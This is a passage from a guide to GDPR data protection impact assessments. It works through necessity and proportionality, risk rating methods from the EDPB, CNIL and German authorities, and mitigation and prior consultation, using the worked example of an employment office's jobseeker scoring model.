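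The burden a measure places on people depends on its scope, extent and intensity. Scope means how many people it affects, including bystanders whose data it picks up. Extent covers the amount and kind of data and how long the controller keeps them. Intensity depends on how much the data reveal about a person's private life, whether the measure affects vulnerable people, and whether it involves automated decisions with a margin of error.

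Two of the Court's cases on telephone data show how interferences can differ in intensity. In *Tele2 Sverige*, national law required providers to keep traffic and location data for all their subscribers. These data could reveal a person's habits, movements and social contacts, and the Court considered the interference particularly serious. In *Ministerio Fiscal*, the police wanted only the names, and if necessary the addresses, of people whose SIM cards had been active in one stolen phone over 12 days. The Court did not consider this interference serious. According to the EDPS, a key factor was that the police could not build a profile of anyone from the data.

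The EDPS (2020) summary of both tests suggests safeguards such as processing less data, setting an expiry date and arranging specific oversight.

A controller cannot apply the guides mechanically, because a law must serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, whereas a company may process data for an ordinary commercial purpose. The EDPS distinguishes its guidelines from a controller's DPIA, calling them a kind of "DPIA on the law" that is more abstract and also covers harm to society as a whole. Many of the factors are the same, though, and the questions are just as useful for a single project.

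### Face recognition at airports

The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) is a good model of how to compare alternatives. Several EU airports were testing face recognition to speed passengers through security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounge entry, and the French regulator asked which designs the GDPR permits. Although the opinion concerns the GDPR's rules on security, storage periods and data protection by design rather than Article 35, the EDPB assessed the necessity and proportionality of each design, and it cites the opinion as guidance on both in the 2026 template.

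In all four designs, the passenger enrols and software turns a picture of their face into a numerical representation. At the checkpoint, a camera photographs the passenger and the system looks for a match. The designs differ in where the face data are stored, who controls them and how many records the system searches.

| Where the face data are | Who controls access | What the system compares | Storage period | EDPB's conclusion |
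|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's own device | Passenger | One face with one record | Set at enrolment, for example until the passport expires | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| Airport database | Passenger, who holds the key | One face with one record | For example, a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards and a justified storage period |
| Airport database | Airport operator | One face with those of all enrolled passengers expected over several days | Typically 48 hours | Incompatible with the GDPR |
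| Airline's cloud storage | Airline or its cloud provider | One face with those of up to all the airline's customers | Potentially as long as the customer has an account | Incompatible with the GDPR |

The first two designs could pass the necessity test only if the controller demonstrates that nothing less intrusive would work as well. It might, for instance, show that the system is faster than staff who compare the name on a boarding pass with an identity document. At checkpoints where nobody checks identity documents, the controller could not show this, and the EDPB concluded that a face check would be excessive because it would add data to a process that works without them.

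The other two designs failed, mainly because the first two would also speed up the queue while leaving passengers in control of their data. The EDPB added that airports could get a similar result without biometric data, although checks might take longer. This second reason is less convincing. If a slower manual check counts as a similar result, it should rule out the first two designs as well, but the EDPB left those open because they might be faster. The difficulty arises because the EDPB does not specify how much worse an alternative may perform before the controller can reject it for not working "as effectively".

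On proportionality, the EDPB considered the benefit, a slight gain in convenience and speed, relatively minor. It weighed this against the harm from a breach of a central database. Thieves could use the stolen data to identify many people in other places, and passengers cannot change their faces as they could a password. Deleting the data after 48 hours would reduce the risk, but the EDPB did not treat this as decisive because the operator could later extend the period. In the first two designs, the passenger's control over the data helps offset the intrusion.

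The airports planned to rely on passengers' consent. The EDPB did not rule on whether that consent would be valid, but it said that both tests apply even when people have explicitly agreed.

The EDPB did not measure queues itself, but left each controller to prove its case "with factual elements" and to consider alternative scenarios. The opinion is therefore a better model for comparing how intrusive designs are than for showing how well they work, and a DPIA has to do both.

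### From compliance items to evidence

Controllers that relied on the 2017 guidelines had little reason to make such comparisons. Annex 2 of the guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party's checklist for an acceptable DPIA, has a heading for necessity and proportionality. Under it, the controller has to list its measures on:

- a specific and legitimate purpose, a legal basis, relevant and limited data, and limited storage
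- the rights of data subjects, such as information, access, correction, erasure and objection
- contracts with processors, transfers outside the EU and prior consultation with the regulator.

The checklist requires the controller to limit the data to what is necessary, so a careful controller would at least ask whether it needs each item. But nothing under the heading requires the controller to show that the processing achieves its purpose, or to compare it with another way of achieving that purpose.

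The 2026 template puts most of these items in section 2 and covers necessity and proportionality separately in section 3. There, the controller first explains how the processing could harm people even if everything works as designed, so that these harms can be weighed against the benefits. It then assesses whether the processing is effective and the least intrusive option. The EDPB wants the controller to examine whether the processing "demonstrably works as intended, at least to the appropriate or required level". The controller has to provide evidence, for example on the alternatives it considered and how well each achieved the purpose.

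To judge proportionality, the controller compares the benefits with the harms it has just identified. The draft is unclear about whose benefits count. In the form, the EDPB mentions benefits to the data subject and "collectively", while in the explainer it adds benefits to the organisation. The difference matters to a company whose project mainly increases its own profits, and the final version should settle it.

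The template's explainer also lists failure of a required test among the reasons to abandon the processing. But the form has only one open box for each test, so a controller could complete both with general statements.

### A real test or a checklist?

Article 35(7)(b) can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, processing is necessary and proportionate if it complies with the GDPR's principles, so the controller can work through the list in Annex 2. On the broad reading, the controller must also show that the processing achieves its purpose and that a less intrusive alternative would not be enough. If it cannot show this, it must change or drop the project.

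The narrow reading is practical because a small organisation can complete a checklist without running trials, and a regulator can check the same items in every DPIA. It also has some legal support, since the EDPB endorsed the 2017 guidelines and the EDPS developed its tests for lawmakers, who limit the rights of whole populations. Arguably, a business introducing a new booking system should not have to justify it as a parliament justifies a surveillance law.

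The wording of Article 35(7) favours the broad reading. Paragraph (d) already covers the measures that demonstrate compliance, so paragraph (b) would add very little if it were also about compliance. Annex 2 shows this overlap, since the Working Party lists compliance measures under paragraph (b) but cites paragraph (d) as their source.

The employment office could also satisfy the whole checklist, with a legal basis, a clear purpose, a short retention period and a full privacy notice, and still use a model that picks people no better than chance. The EDPB's template now follows the broad reading, but it is voluntary and still a draft, and a court could disagree. Compliance still matters to the result, because short storage and a working right to object reduce the effect on people's rights.

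A more difficult objection to the broad reading itself is that the controller assesses its own processing. It chooses the purpose, collects the evidence and weighs benefits that are often its own against harms to other people. It can also word the purpose so that only its preferred tool can achieve it. If the office's purpose were "to rank registrants with a predictive model", a caseworker's interview could not count as an alternative.

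The controller can fix the wording by stating the purpose as the problem it wants to solve, as the EDPS recommends in step 3, without mentioning the tool. A weak purpose can also fail at the weighing stage. In the airport opinion, the EDPB accepted faster passenger flow as the purpose without asking whether airports needed it, but gave it little weight.

Another reply is that the controller's judgement is not final. The controller must be able to prove its reasoning, and a regulator or court can examine it afterwards, as happened when a Swedish school and South Wales Police used face recognition. The DPO's advice and the views of the people affected can also expose a one-sided argument before the processing starts. But these checks are limited, because outsiders see few DPIAs in advance and a regulator may not examine one until years later.

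The objection is therefore stronger against proportionality than against necessity. If the office records how it compared its options, someone else can repeat the comparison and find a mistake, but nobody can check in the same way whether the office gave enough weight to jobseekers' privacy. Controllers should be most cautious about their own judgement of proportionality, particularly when the benefit is small.

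### The employment office compares four methods

To decide how to fill its 12,000 counselling places, the employment office tests four methods on records from a year before the programme began. Nobody received counselling then, so the records show what happened to each person without it.

| Method | Data used | Places that go to people who would otherwise stay out of work | Gain over the previous row |
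|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | Interview and existing file | 5,400 (45%) | n/a |
| Three-question rule | Three answers on the registration form | 6,600 (55%) | 1,200 |
| Model without health data | Age, education, work history, benefit history and address | 6,840 (57%) | 240 |
| Model with health data | The same, plus health limits | 6,960 (58%) | 120 |

The three-question rule is a simple points system with questions such as how long ago the person last worked. One registrant in four would stay out of work, so a lottery would give about 25% of the offers to such people. All four methods do better than that, so all are effective to some degree.

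If the office had compared the full model only with its caseworkers, it would have reported 1,560 more well-placed people and probably stopped there. But the simple rule accounts for 1,200 of them, so the choice of comparison affects the result more than the quality of the model does.

The office's easiest decision is to drop the health data. It would have to ask 60,000 people about their health to place 120 more people well, or 500 for each extra person placed well. Health data are sensitive and need a stronger justification, and the gain of one percentage point might not appear in another year's records. The office also removes past disability benefits from the benefit history.

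Before dropping the data, the office should check who the 120 people are. If most of them have a disability, dropping the data would take places away from a group that needs them. The office could deal with this by letting caseworkers consider health when a jobseeker raises it, which would involve far fewer people's data.

The choice between the model and the rule is closer. The rule places 240 fewer people well than the model, so on a strict view it does not achieve the purpose "as effectively", and the model passes the necessity test. On the looser standard that the EDPB used when it treated manual airport checks as achieving a similar result, a difference of two percentage points might be too small to matter, and the model would fail. The office should also test a combination, such as the rule for clear cases and an interview for borderline ones. If the combination reached 57%, the office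 would not need the model.

If the model passes, the office has to weigh the 240 people against the burden of scoring 60,000. Even a well-placed offer of counselling may not help. If it got one in ten of the 240 into work, the model would help 24 more people a year find jobs.

On the other side, the rule and the model both sort all 60,000 people, but the rule uses three answers that each person can see and correct. The model uses their work history, benefit history and address, which the office has to send to a vendor, and a prediction about each person stays on file for at least two years. Of the people scored, 48,000 will not get a place.

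The office could reduce this drawback by scoring only the people who say they want counselling. It could also set an end date for the model and repeat the comparison before renewing it. With those changes, it would have an arguable but thin case for taking the model forward to the risk assessment. If the office finds in that assessment that the model seriously harms the people being scored, 240 better-placed offers are unlikely to outweigh the harm, and the office would have to use the three questions instead.

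## How are risks to people identified and rated?

The employment office's justification for its scoring model is weak, and it holds only if the model does not seriously harm the people it scores. The office has to check this in the third element of the DPIA, the risk assessment. Article 35(7)(c) of the GDPR requires "an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects" but sets no method, so controllers have to rely on regulators' guidance and on the GDPR's recitals, which help to interpret the articles but are not binding.

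### Whose risks, and which harms

A Data Protection Impact Assessment assesses risks to people. Many confuse these with risks to systems, as the privacy consultant Olejnik notes in *Guidelines to Data Protection Impact Assessment*.

Article 35(7)(c) mentions only data subjects, but processing can harm other people too. Article 35(1) refers more broadly to "natural persons", and Article 35(7)(d) to "other persons concerned". If a mother's address leaks from a register, the leak also reveals where her children live, even if the register does not mention them. A careful controller would include the children in its assessment.

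Besides privacy, free speech, free movement and equal treatment, the Article 29 Working Party counted liberty and freedom of thought, conscience and religion among the rights at stake. A project team may find it hard to start from such an abstract list. Recital 75 is more concrete. It covers physical, material and non-material damage, and gives these examples:

- discrimination
- identity theft, fraud and other financial loss
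- damage to someone's reputation
- disclosure of data protected by professional secrecy, such as a doctor's notes
- unauthorised reversal of pseudonymisation, which reconnects data to the people whose names the controller had replaced
- any other significant economic or social disadvantage
- loss of rights, or of control over one's own data.

Loss of control can count as harm even if nobody has yet lost money or been insulted. The recital also lists circumstances that can create risk, such as sensitive data, predictions about someone's work or finances, vulnerable people and large numbers of data subjects. Several of these apply to the office's scoring.

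Under recital 76, the controller must make an "objective assessment" of how likely and how severe a risk is, based on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Recital 90 adds the sources of the risk to these factors. Few controllers have the figures to calculate a probability, but they can realistically be expected to give reasons and evidence that someone outside the project could check.

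### From risk source to impact

A worry such as "the data could be misused" is too vague to rate. Regulators therefore break a risk down into a chain of cause and effect. The EDPB defines the links in its explainer to the 2026 template:

- The **risk source** is the origin or underlying cause, such as a software bug, a dishonest employee or an unnecessarily long retention period.
- The **threat** is a circumstance or event that could adversely affect people's rights, such as disclosure, inaccurate data or the linking of separate records.
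- The **impact** is what follows for the people concerned.

Suppose the employment office lets every caseworker open every file. A caseworker looks up a neighbour, and the whole street learns about the neighbour's debts. The source of the risk is the overly broad access, the threat is the snooping, and the impact is the humiliation. After separating these, the office can ask how many staff have such access, how often anyone checks what they open, and how much the files reveal.

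The template has a column for each link, and another in which the controller explains how the threat could come about. Controllers may list only the threats, because security staff already know how to do that. But an entry such as "unauthorised access to the register" is incomplete because it leaves out the harm to people, which might be embarrassment for most jobseekers and physical danger for a few.

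### Processing that works and processing that fails

In section 3.1 of the EDPB's template, the controller lists the risks that remain when the system runs as planned and nobody breaks a rule. According to the EDPB's explainer, these risks come from choices such as the purpose, the use of a unique identifier that makes people easy to track, or how long the controller keeps the data. For example, an employer that lawfully records every keystroke may make its staff afraid to write to their union.

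In section 4.1, the controller lists risks that arise when something does not go as planned. The EDPB's examples include misconfigured systems, data sent to the wrong person, accounts left open after an employee leaves, missing software updates, abuse by staff, and attacks such as ransomware.

The controller then rates both sets of risks in a single table, but where it first records a risk can affect the proportionality assessment. There, the EDPB has the controller weigh benefits against the results of section 3.1 and does not mention those of section 4.1. If the office recorded an unfair score as a malfunction, it could leave the unfairness out of that assessment. The EDPB's own practice is broader, since its opinion on airports weighed the possible theft of a central face database. A controller would do well to weigh the serious risks from both sections.

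The boundary is also unclear in places. The office plans for caseworkers to decide and for the score to inform them. If they simply follow the score, the processing departs from its design, although no attacker is involved and perhaps no rule has been broken. But busy staff are likely to use a ready-made answer if they are given one, so the problem also seems to be part of the design.

### What the 2017 checklist leaves out

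Controllers who followed the 2017 guidelines were less likely to notice harms from processing that works as intended. In its checklist for an acceptable DPIA, the Working Party framed the risks around three events: illegitimate access to data, its undesired modification, and its disappearance. These match the classic aims of information security, which are to keep data confidential, intact and available.

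A controller could examine all three events thoroughly and still miss that:

- its software makes unfair decisions from accurate data
- people avoid a service, or censor themselves, because they know that it records them
- staff use data in a way that the controller permits but the data subjects would never expect.

The Working Party wrote "events including" these three, so it did not intend a closed list. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it recognised that a DPIA may become necessary because a new group has become vulnerable to discrimination. The checklist still has this gap, however, and it is the part a busy project team is most likely to use.

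The three events are worth keeping because they are concrete, they apply to almost any processing, and most organisations already have staff who can assess them. The EDPB still requires controllers to cover them in the template, as the minimum for risks that arise when something goes wrong.

### The French method, step by step

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, offers a complete method in three guides, which are still available through CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* page. The method in CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015) is an adaptation of EBIOS, a risk management method from the French national cybersecurity agency. This origin helps to explain its emphasis on security. In outline, the controller:

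1. describes the processing, the data and the assets that support them
2. lists the safeguards that already exist or that it plans
3. identifies the risk sources, meaning the people or things that could cause harm by accident or on purpose, and what they are capable of
4. takes each of three "feared events" (illegitimate access, unwanted change and disappearance), works out what it would do to people, and rates its severity
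5. lists the threats that could bring about each event, and rates the likelihood of each threat
6. gives each risk the severity of its feared event and the likelihood of its most likely threat
7. places the risks on a map, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and decides whether they are acceptable.

The CNIL uses "risk source" to mean someone or something that acts, such as a trainee, a hacker, a virus or a flood. The EDPB uses the term more broadly, so the purpose of the processing can also be a risk source.

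The CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) has a four-level severity scale. The CNIL stresses that its examples are only illustrations and that the right level depends on the context.

| Severity | What people would face | Some of the CNIL's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor inconvenience, easily overcome | Having to repeat formalities; junk mail |
| 2. Limited | Considerable inconvenience, overcome with some difficulty | A missed promotion; loss of access to a public service; inaccurate profiling |
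| 3. Significant | Serious consequences, overcome only with real hardship | Loss of a job or home; discrimination; depression |
| 4. Maximum | Serious or permanent consequences that people may never overcome | Inability to work; loss of family ties; death |

The CNIL rates likelihood by how easily a risk source could exploit the weaknesses of an asset. It illustrates the four levels with the theft of paper files. The likelihood is negligible (1) if the files are in a room with a badge reader and an access code, and limited (2) if there is only a badge reader. It is significant (3) if the files are in offices that visitors reach after checking in at reception, and maximum (4) if they are in a public lobby.

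The controller can then adjust both ratings. Severity might rise if the data make people easy to identify or have many recipients, and likelihood might rise if the system is open to the internet. The CNIL expects a written justification for each estimate. This is probably the most useful part of the method, because a reader who disagrees with a rating can see the assumption behind it.

One weakness of this method is that the controller considers only the most likely threat and ignores how threats add up. If there were ten independent ways for a file to leak in a given year, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%, but the controller would rate the risk as if there were only one way.

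The likelihood scale also does not suit harms that come from normal operation, because it rates how likely someone is to exploit a weakness in an asset. A model can give a person an unfair score without anyone exploiting a weakness.

There is also no obvious place to record such a harm. The risk table in the CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) has three rows, one for each feared event. In a separate part, the controller marks its arrangements for other data protection requirements, such as purpose, data quality and the right to object, as acceptable or in need of improvement. No row in either part is about discrimination, so the employment office could complete both without considering whether its score is fair. The CNIL encourages controllers to adapt the templates, so the office could add a row, but it would have to think of the problem first.

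### The German alternative

Germany's regulators begin with what the law requires instead of with feared events. The model set out in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), adopted by the conference of German data protection authorities, sorts the GDPR's requirements under seven protection goals. Availability, integrity and confidentiality are the familiar security aims. The other four are:

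- data minimisation
- transparency
- unlinkability, which means keeping data collected for different purposes apart
- intervenability, which means that people can have data corrected or deleted and can challenge what the controller does with them.

The 23 requirements on the authorities' list include profiling without errors or discrimination, and the ability to intervene in automated decisions. An office using the German model would therefore be prompted to consider fairness, which it could overlook if it used the French risk table.

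The German model is limited to data protection law, and the controller must settle the purpose and legal basis before using it. It mainly helps controllers choose and check safeguards, and it includes a catalogue of measures they can compare with their own. The French guides describe more vividly what a harm means for the person who suffers it. Since controllers may choose their own method, they can use the German goals to look for risks and the French severity scale to rate them.

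### The employment office rates its risks

The EDPB notes that controllers usually calculate the level of a risk with a simple formula:

**risk = likelihood × severity**

The CNIL's guides take a similar approach, but they plot severity and likelihood on a map instead of multiplying them. A controller typically uses scales of two to five levels and decides for itself which results it will accept.

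The employment office uses scales from 1 to 4 and treats a score of 8 or more as unacceptable. It adopts the CNIL's severity levels. For likelihood, it writes its own scale, which also works for harms that involve no attacker: 1 means hardly ever, 2 sometimes, 3 often and 4 almost always. It rates each risk with the planned safeguards in place, which the EDPB calls the inherent risk. (Elsewhere in risk management, that term often means the risk before any safeguards.)

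| Risk | Where it comes from | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly scores women returning from care leave as needing no help | The design of the model | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Caseworkers follow the score unthinkingly | Departure from the plan | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| A leak exposes the address of someone hiding from a violent partner | Error or attack | 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes, on the score alone |

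**Care leave.** The office's records count care leave as employment because the employment contract continues. The data therefore show an unbroken career, and the model predicts a quick return to work. The office checks this against the old records on which it compared its four methods. The model would have offered counselling to 46% of everyone who stayed out of work for a year, but to 240, or 30%, of the 800 women in that group who had returned from care leave. At the 46% rate, about 125 more of these women would have had a place. The office rates the severity as 3 because the women could lose months of income and the error affects one group systematically.

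One risk is that caseworkers will follow the score, which appears at the top of the screen. They have a few minutes for each file, and in a trial they almost always followed it. The office rates the severity as 2, since a jobseeker who misses out can ask for another interview.

The office considers a leak from the register very unlikely, because it encrypts the register and few people can search it. If a leak happened, a person whose data was exposed could be killed.

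### What the scores hide

On these figures, the office would deal with the women's scores first, the caseworkers second, and the hidden address not at all. It should be wary of that result, because the formula treats rankings as quantities. The Open University's *Privacy Risk Assessment* describes the four levels, from negligible to maximum, as an "ordinal scale", meaning the numbers show only their order. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

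Multiplication requires that kind of assumption. A remote chance of a killing (1×4) and an occasional missed promotion (2×2) both score 4, although hardly anyone would consider them equal. The office could just as well number its severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 20, in the same order. The leak would then score 20, the care leave error 12 and the caseworkers' habit 8, so the least urgent risk would become the most urgent without any change in the facts.

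The EDPB partly corrects for this in a footnote to the explainer, where it states that a risk may be unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, however rarely the controller expects the event to occur. The Working Party had already given illegitimate access that threatens someone's life as an example of an unacceptable risk. With a threshold of 8, a risk of maximum severity (4) would pass only if its likelihood were rated 1, as the leak's is.

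So the office adds a rule that any risk of severity 4 needs further attention, whatever its score. For the EDPB, an unacceptable risk is one that the controller must reduce further before the processing starts. The rule cannot mean that the office must give up its register, since almost any list of addresses could expose someone in hiding, but the office should at least ask whether the vendor needs addresses.

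The results also depend heavily on small differences of judgement. Each of the three would change if the office moved one rating by a single level:

- If the office treated the care leave error as "inaccurate profiling", which the CNIL puts at level 2, instead of discrimination, which it puts at level 3, the score would fall from 9 to 6.
- If it decided that caseworkers follow the score often rather than almost always, that score would also fall to 6.
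- If it remembered that a violent partner might know someone who works there, it might raise the likelihood of the leak to 2, and the score would double to 8.

A project team that wants to proceed can find a defensible reason for each lower rating. The office can guard against this by recording the evidence for each rating and any other level it seriously considered. If choosing another level would change the verdict, someone outside the project should review the rating.

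Rating the risks separately can also hide how they combine. An attentive caseworker might notice that a woman has been away from work for two years and offer her a place despite her score. If caseworkers follow the score without question, nobody corrects the model's error. The office should therefore rate the care leave error assuming that caseworkers will behave as they did in the trial, not as the plan says they should.

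The EDPB uses the term "modulating factors" for circumstances that raise or lower a risk without causing it. A large number of data subjects or a group that depends on the controller would raise it, and existing safeguards would lower it. But the inherent risk rating already takes the planned safeguards into account. If the office rated the leak as unlikely because of encryption, and then lowered the risk rating again for the same reason, it would count the encryption twice.

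With these precautions, the scores are a reasonable way to decide which problem to work on first, but they are much weaker evidence that a problem is small enough to ignore.

### Can a right be scored at all?

A more basic objection is that better scales would not help, because a right is either respected or breached. If the employment office had no legal ground for its scoring, it would breach the rights of 60,000 people a year, even if each of them suffered little. On this view, a controller that rates risks to rights treats breaches like faulty parts in a factory, where a certain number is tolerable. The ratings also draw attention away from the right and towards the damage, so an unlawful practice that leaves no visible victims may be rated low risk.

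The GDPR refers to risks to rights, and its recitals call for an estimate of their likelihood and severity. Controllers therefore have to make these estimates, but the legal duty does not show that estimating risks to rights in this way makes sense.

A better reply is that the rating applies to an uncertain event, such as a leak from a register, rather than to the right itself. Engineers estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse without treating the right to life as a matter of degree. Judges also grade the severity of what happens to a right. In its cases on telephone data, the EU's Court of Justice found one interference with privacy particularly serious and another not serious.

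These replies justify using ratings to anticipate breaches, but not accepting a known breach because its score is low. The CNIL describes fundamental principles and rights as "non-negotiable", regardless of how severe or likely the risks are, and uses ratings only to choose safeguards. The EDPB's template similarly has the controller examine legal grounds, data subjects' rights, necessity and proportionality before rating any risks.

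The separation works well for a requirement such as a legal ground, which the controller can check before it starts. It is harder to apply to discrimination, which may be uncertain beforehand and unlawful once it occurs. The office can reasonably estimate how often its model will underrate women returning from care leave. It must also answer the separate legal question of whether equality law allows the resulting disadvantage, even if a better model lowers the score from 9 to 6. If the law does not allow it, the office has to remove the disadvantage or stop using the model.

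## What counts as a measure against risk, and what if the risk stays high?

The employment office has rated two of its three risks as too high, and its own rule on severe harm requires it to reassess the third. It now needs measures against them. Such measures are the fourth element of a DPIA, and Article 35(7)(d) of the GDPR requires the controller to set them out and take account of the interests of data subjects and other people affected.

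### What a measure has to do

In its 2026 template, the EDPB mentions technical, legal or contractual, and organisational measures. Encryption is technical, a clause that bars a vendor from reusing records is contractual, and a rule on who may open a file is organisational. Most risks need a mix of these. Encryption, for example, doesn't protect against a colleague with a valid password.

For each measure added after rating the risks, the controller records which risk it reduces, explains how appropriate and effective it is, and marks its status. Naming the risk matters because a measure can be good practice and still not reduce the risk in question. The Article 29 Working Party noted that encryption and pseudonymisation are only examples of measures, and that the right ones depend on the context and the risks. For personal data on laptops, it suggested full disk encryption, sound key management,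 access control and secure backups.

The controller should also explain whether the measure lowers the likelihood of harm or its severity. Disk encryption makes a stolen laptop less likely to expose personal data. A shorter retention period makes a leak less severe because less data can leak, and a fast appeal makes a wrong decision less severe because the person waits days instead of months. If the controller cannot say whether likelihood or severity would change, as with "staff are aware of the importance of privacy", it has probably not found a measure.

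The template has three levels of status, which the EDPB defines in its explainer:

- Planned: the controller has decided that it needs the measure but has not deployed it.
- Partially implemented: some of the measure is in place, but important aspects are missing.
- Implemented: the measure operates in the live system, and there is evidence that it works as intended.

A policy that every employee has signed but nobody follows does not meet the last definition. A new system can also have only a few implemented measures when the controller writes the DPIA, because it is not yet live. Most of the measures will be commitments, and someone has to check later that the controller carried them out.

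### Why the starting level can mislead

In the EDPB's template, the controller rates each risk twice. It first rates the inherent risk, taking into account the measures it planned from the outset. It then adds further measures, judges how far they help, and rates the residual risk.

Taking safeguards into account when rating risk has a practical advantage. A rating that ignored them all would describe a system nobody intends to run, such as a register of jobseekers without passwords, and nearly every risk would come out as high.

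The drawback is that a planned measure lowers the inherent risk as much as a working one. Suppose the office had not yet encrypted its register and rated the likelihood of a leak without encryption at 3. The risk would be 3×4=12, above the office's threshold of 8. Planning to encrypt the register would lower the likelihood to 1 and the inherent risk to 4. If the office then launched before encrypting it, jobseekers would face a risk of 12 while the DPIA still showed 4.

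A reader could easily miss the status of the controller's original measures. The controller records it in section 2.3 of the form, where it arranges the measures by GDPR requirement, such as accuracy or storage limitation, but rates the risks in section 4.1, which has no column for the measures' status. An optimistic rating can also end the analysis early, because a controller that finds every inherent risk acceptable has no reason to consider additional measures.

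The office can correct for this by noting beside each rating which measures the rating depends on. If a measure is only planned, the office can add a second rating that leaves it out. A large gap between the two ratings shows which measures must work before launch.

### The four decisions

The form ends with four possible decisions:

- Rejected. The controller abandons the processing. In the explainer, the EDPB gives unacceptable risks, a failed test such as necessity, and advice from the DPO, data subjects or the regulator as possible reasons.
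- Consultation. The controller cannot bring the risks down to an acceptable level and does not want to give up the project, or national law obliges it to consult.
- Approved. The residual risks are acceptable, no national law requires consultation, and the processing may start.
- Conditionally approved. The processing may start only after the controller has met the conditions it lists.

The choice between the last two should depend on whether the measures are already in place. If an acceptable residual risk rating relies on a measure that is only planned, unconditional approval would let the processing start without it. The controller should make that measure a condition of approval and record a responsible team and a date in the template's action plan.

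Conditional approval could also become a way to avoid consulting the regulator. A controller that does not know how to reduce a risk might write "reduce the risk of discrimination" as a condition and proceed. A usable condition names a measure that the controller already has reason to expect will work, and a test that the measure could fail. The draft form makes justifying the decision optional, which seems a mistake, since a regulator would most want to read the reasons.

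### Prior consultation

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing if the DPIA indicates that the risk would be high without measures to reduce it. Read literally, this could require consultation after almost every compulsory DPIA, because a DPIA is compulsory only where processing is likely to be high-risk. The Working Party read the article together with recitals 84 and 94, which refer to risks that the controller cannot reduce with the available technology at a reasonable cost. On this reading, which the EDPB follows in its template, the controller has to consult only if the residual risk is high.

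The Working Party gives two signs of an unacceptably high residual risk. One is that people may suffer significant or irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, such as a threat to their life, a layoff or financial jeopardy. The other is that the harm seems clearly bound to happen, for instance because the controller has not patched a well-known security flaw.

Article 36(5) also allows member states to require consultation whatever the risk. National law can make controllers consult the authority and obtain its authorisation when they perform a task in the public interest, including in social protection and public health. A public employment office would need to check whether its country has such a law.

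The controller sends the authority the complete DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, the DPO's contact details, and the division of responsibilities between the organisations involved. The authority can request anything else it needs.

The supervisory authority then has up to eight weeks to respond, which it can extend by six weeks if the case is complex. It must announce the extension, with reasons, within a month of receiving the request. The authority can also pause the deadline while it waits for information, so a response may take longer than fourteen weeks.

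The authority has to give written advice only if it believes that the processing would infringe the GDPR, for example because the controller has overlooked a risk or done too little about it. It can also use its powers under Article 58, which include demanding information, carrying out an audit, warning the controller that its plan is likely to break the law, ordering changes, and restricting or banning the processing.

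The controller cannot treat the authority's silence as approval. Under Recital 94, the authority can still intervene later, including by banning the processing. A controller that fails to consult when required faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to carry out a required DPIA.

### How often controllers consult

Few controllers request prior consultation. The Dutch regulator, the AP, recorded three consultations in 2023 and five in 2024. In 2024 it also received 613 questions from DPOs and 37,839 data breach notifications.

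There appears to be no current EU total for requests for prior consultation. The numbers below come from *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020), a survey for the Polish portal GDPR.pl. They cover only the regulators that replied, about two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply.

| Country | Requests to date | Fines to date |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
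| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |

The figures are old, and the German one may not cover all regional authorities, but the differences are large. Finland received nearly 40 requests a year, while the Netherlands, with more than three times the population, received five in 2024. Both countries have hospitals, banks and welfare offices with similar systems, so differences in risk probably don't explain the gap. Local habits and how approachable the regulator seems may matter more.

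Fear of fines may explain why controllers make so few requests for consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki report from their own practice that Polish managers do not want to draw the regulator's attention to their plans. Finland and Germany fit this theory, but the UK, Latvia and Iceland had few fines and few requests, and the survey acknowledges that it has too little data to show a cause. The survey also tries to reassure controllers that a consultation yields a binding opinion, which in effect removes the risk of a later finding against them. That goes too far, since Article 36 provides for advice, and the authority can still act if the facts change or turn out to be different.

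Procedure is another obstacle to prior consultation. The first Polish request, in October 2018, failed because it had an incorrect power of attorney and was missing content. Other letters titled "request for prior consultation" were general questions about data protection.

Many controllers may also get their answers informally. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for many large technology companies, says in its annual report that it regularly talks to businesses before they launch a product (DPC (2025)). It had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025 and welcomes contact at the DPIA or design stage, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. After one such engagement, the online marketplace Etsy updated its privacy policy with information about retention periods for its chatbot. Not all of these contacts concern a DPIA.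 An informal conversation also has no statutory deadline, and the company does not have to show the regulator the whole assessment.

The most favourable explanation for a low number of consultations is that DPIAs work, and controllers either find enough measures to reduce the risk or drop the project. The least favourable is that controllers choose ratings that avoid a consultation. They rate the residual risk themselves, and a "high" rating brings a delay of two to three months and the regulator's scrutiny, while a "medium" rating brings neither. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of consultations, because controllers do not report their DPIAs and nobody knows how many ended just below the threshold. A regulator could find out by requesting a sample of DPIAs with medium residual risks and rating them again. Until one does, a low number of consultations is poor evidence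 that little high-risk processing goes ahead.

### Review

Under Article 35(11), the controller must review whether the processing still matches the DPIA when necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The GDPR does not set an interval for these reviews. The Working Party recommends continuous review and regular reassessment as good practice.

Besides new technologies and purposes, the controller should watch for new recipients, functions, combinations of datasets, security measures and transfers abroad. Changes outside the system, such as a new kind of attack, are easier to miss because no one on the project has done anything to prompt a review.

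The duty also covers controllers that did not write a DPIA because the legislator had already assessed the processing. Article 35(10) exempts them only from paragraphs 1 to 7 of Article 35, so paragraph 11 still applies.

### The employment office decides

The office adds a set of measures for each of its three risks. All of them are planned when it makes its decision.

| Risk | Inherent risk | Additional measures | Residual risk |
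|---|---|---|---|
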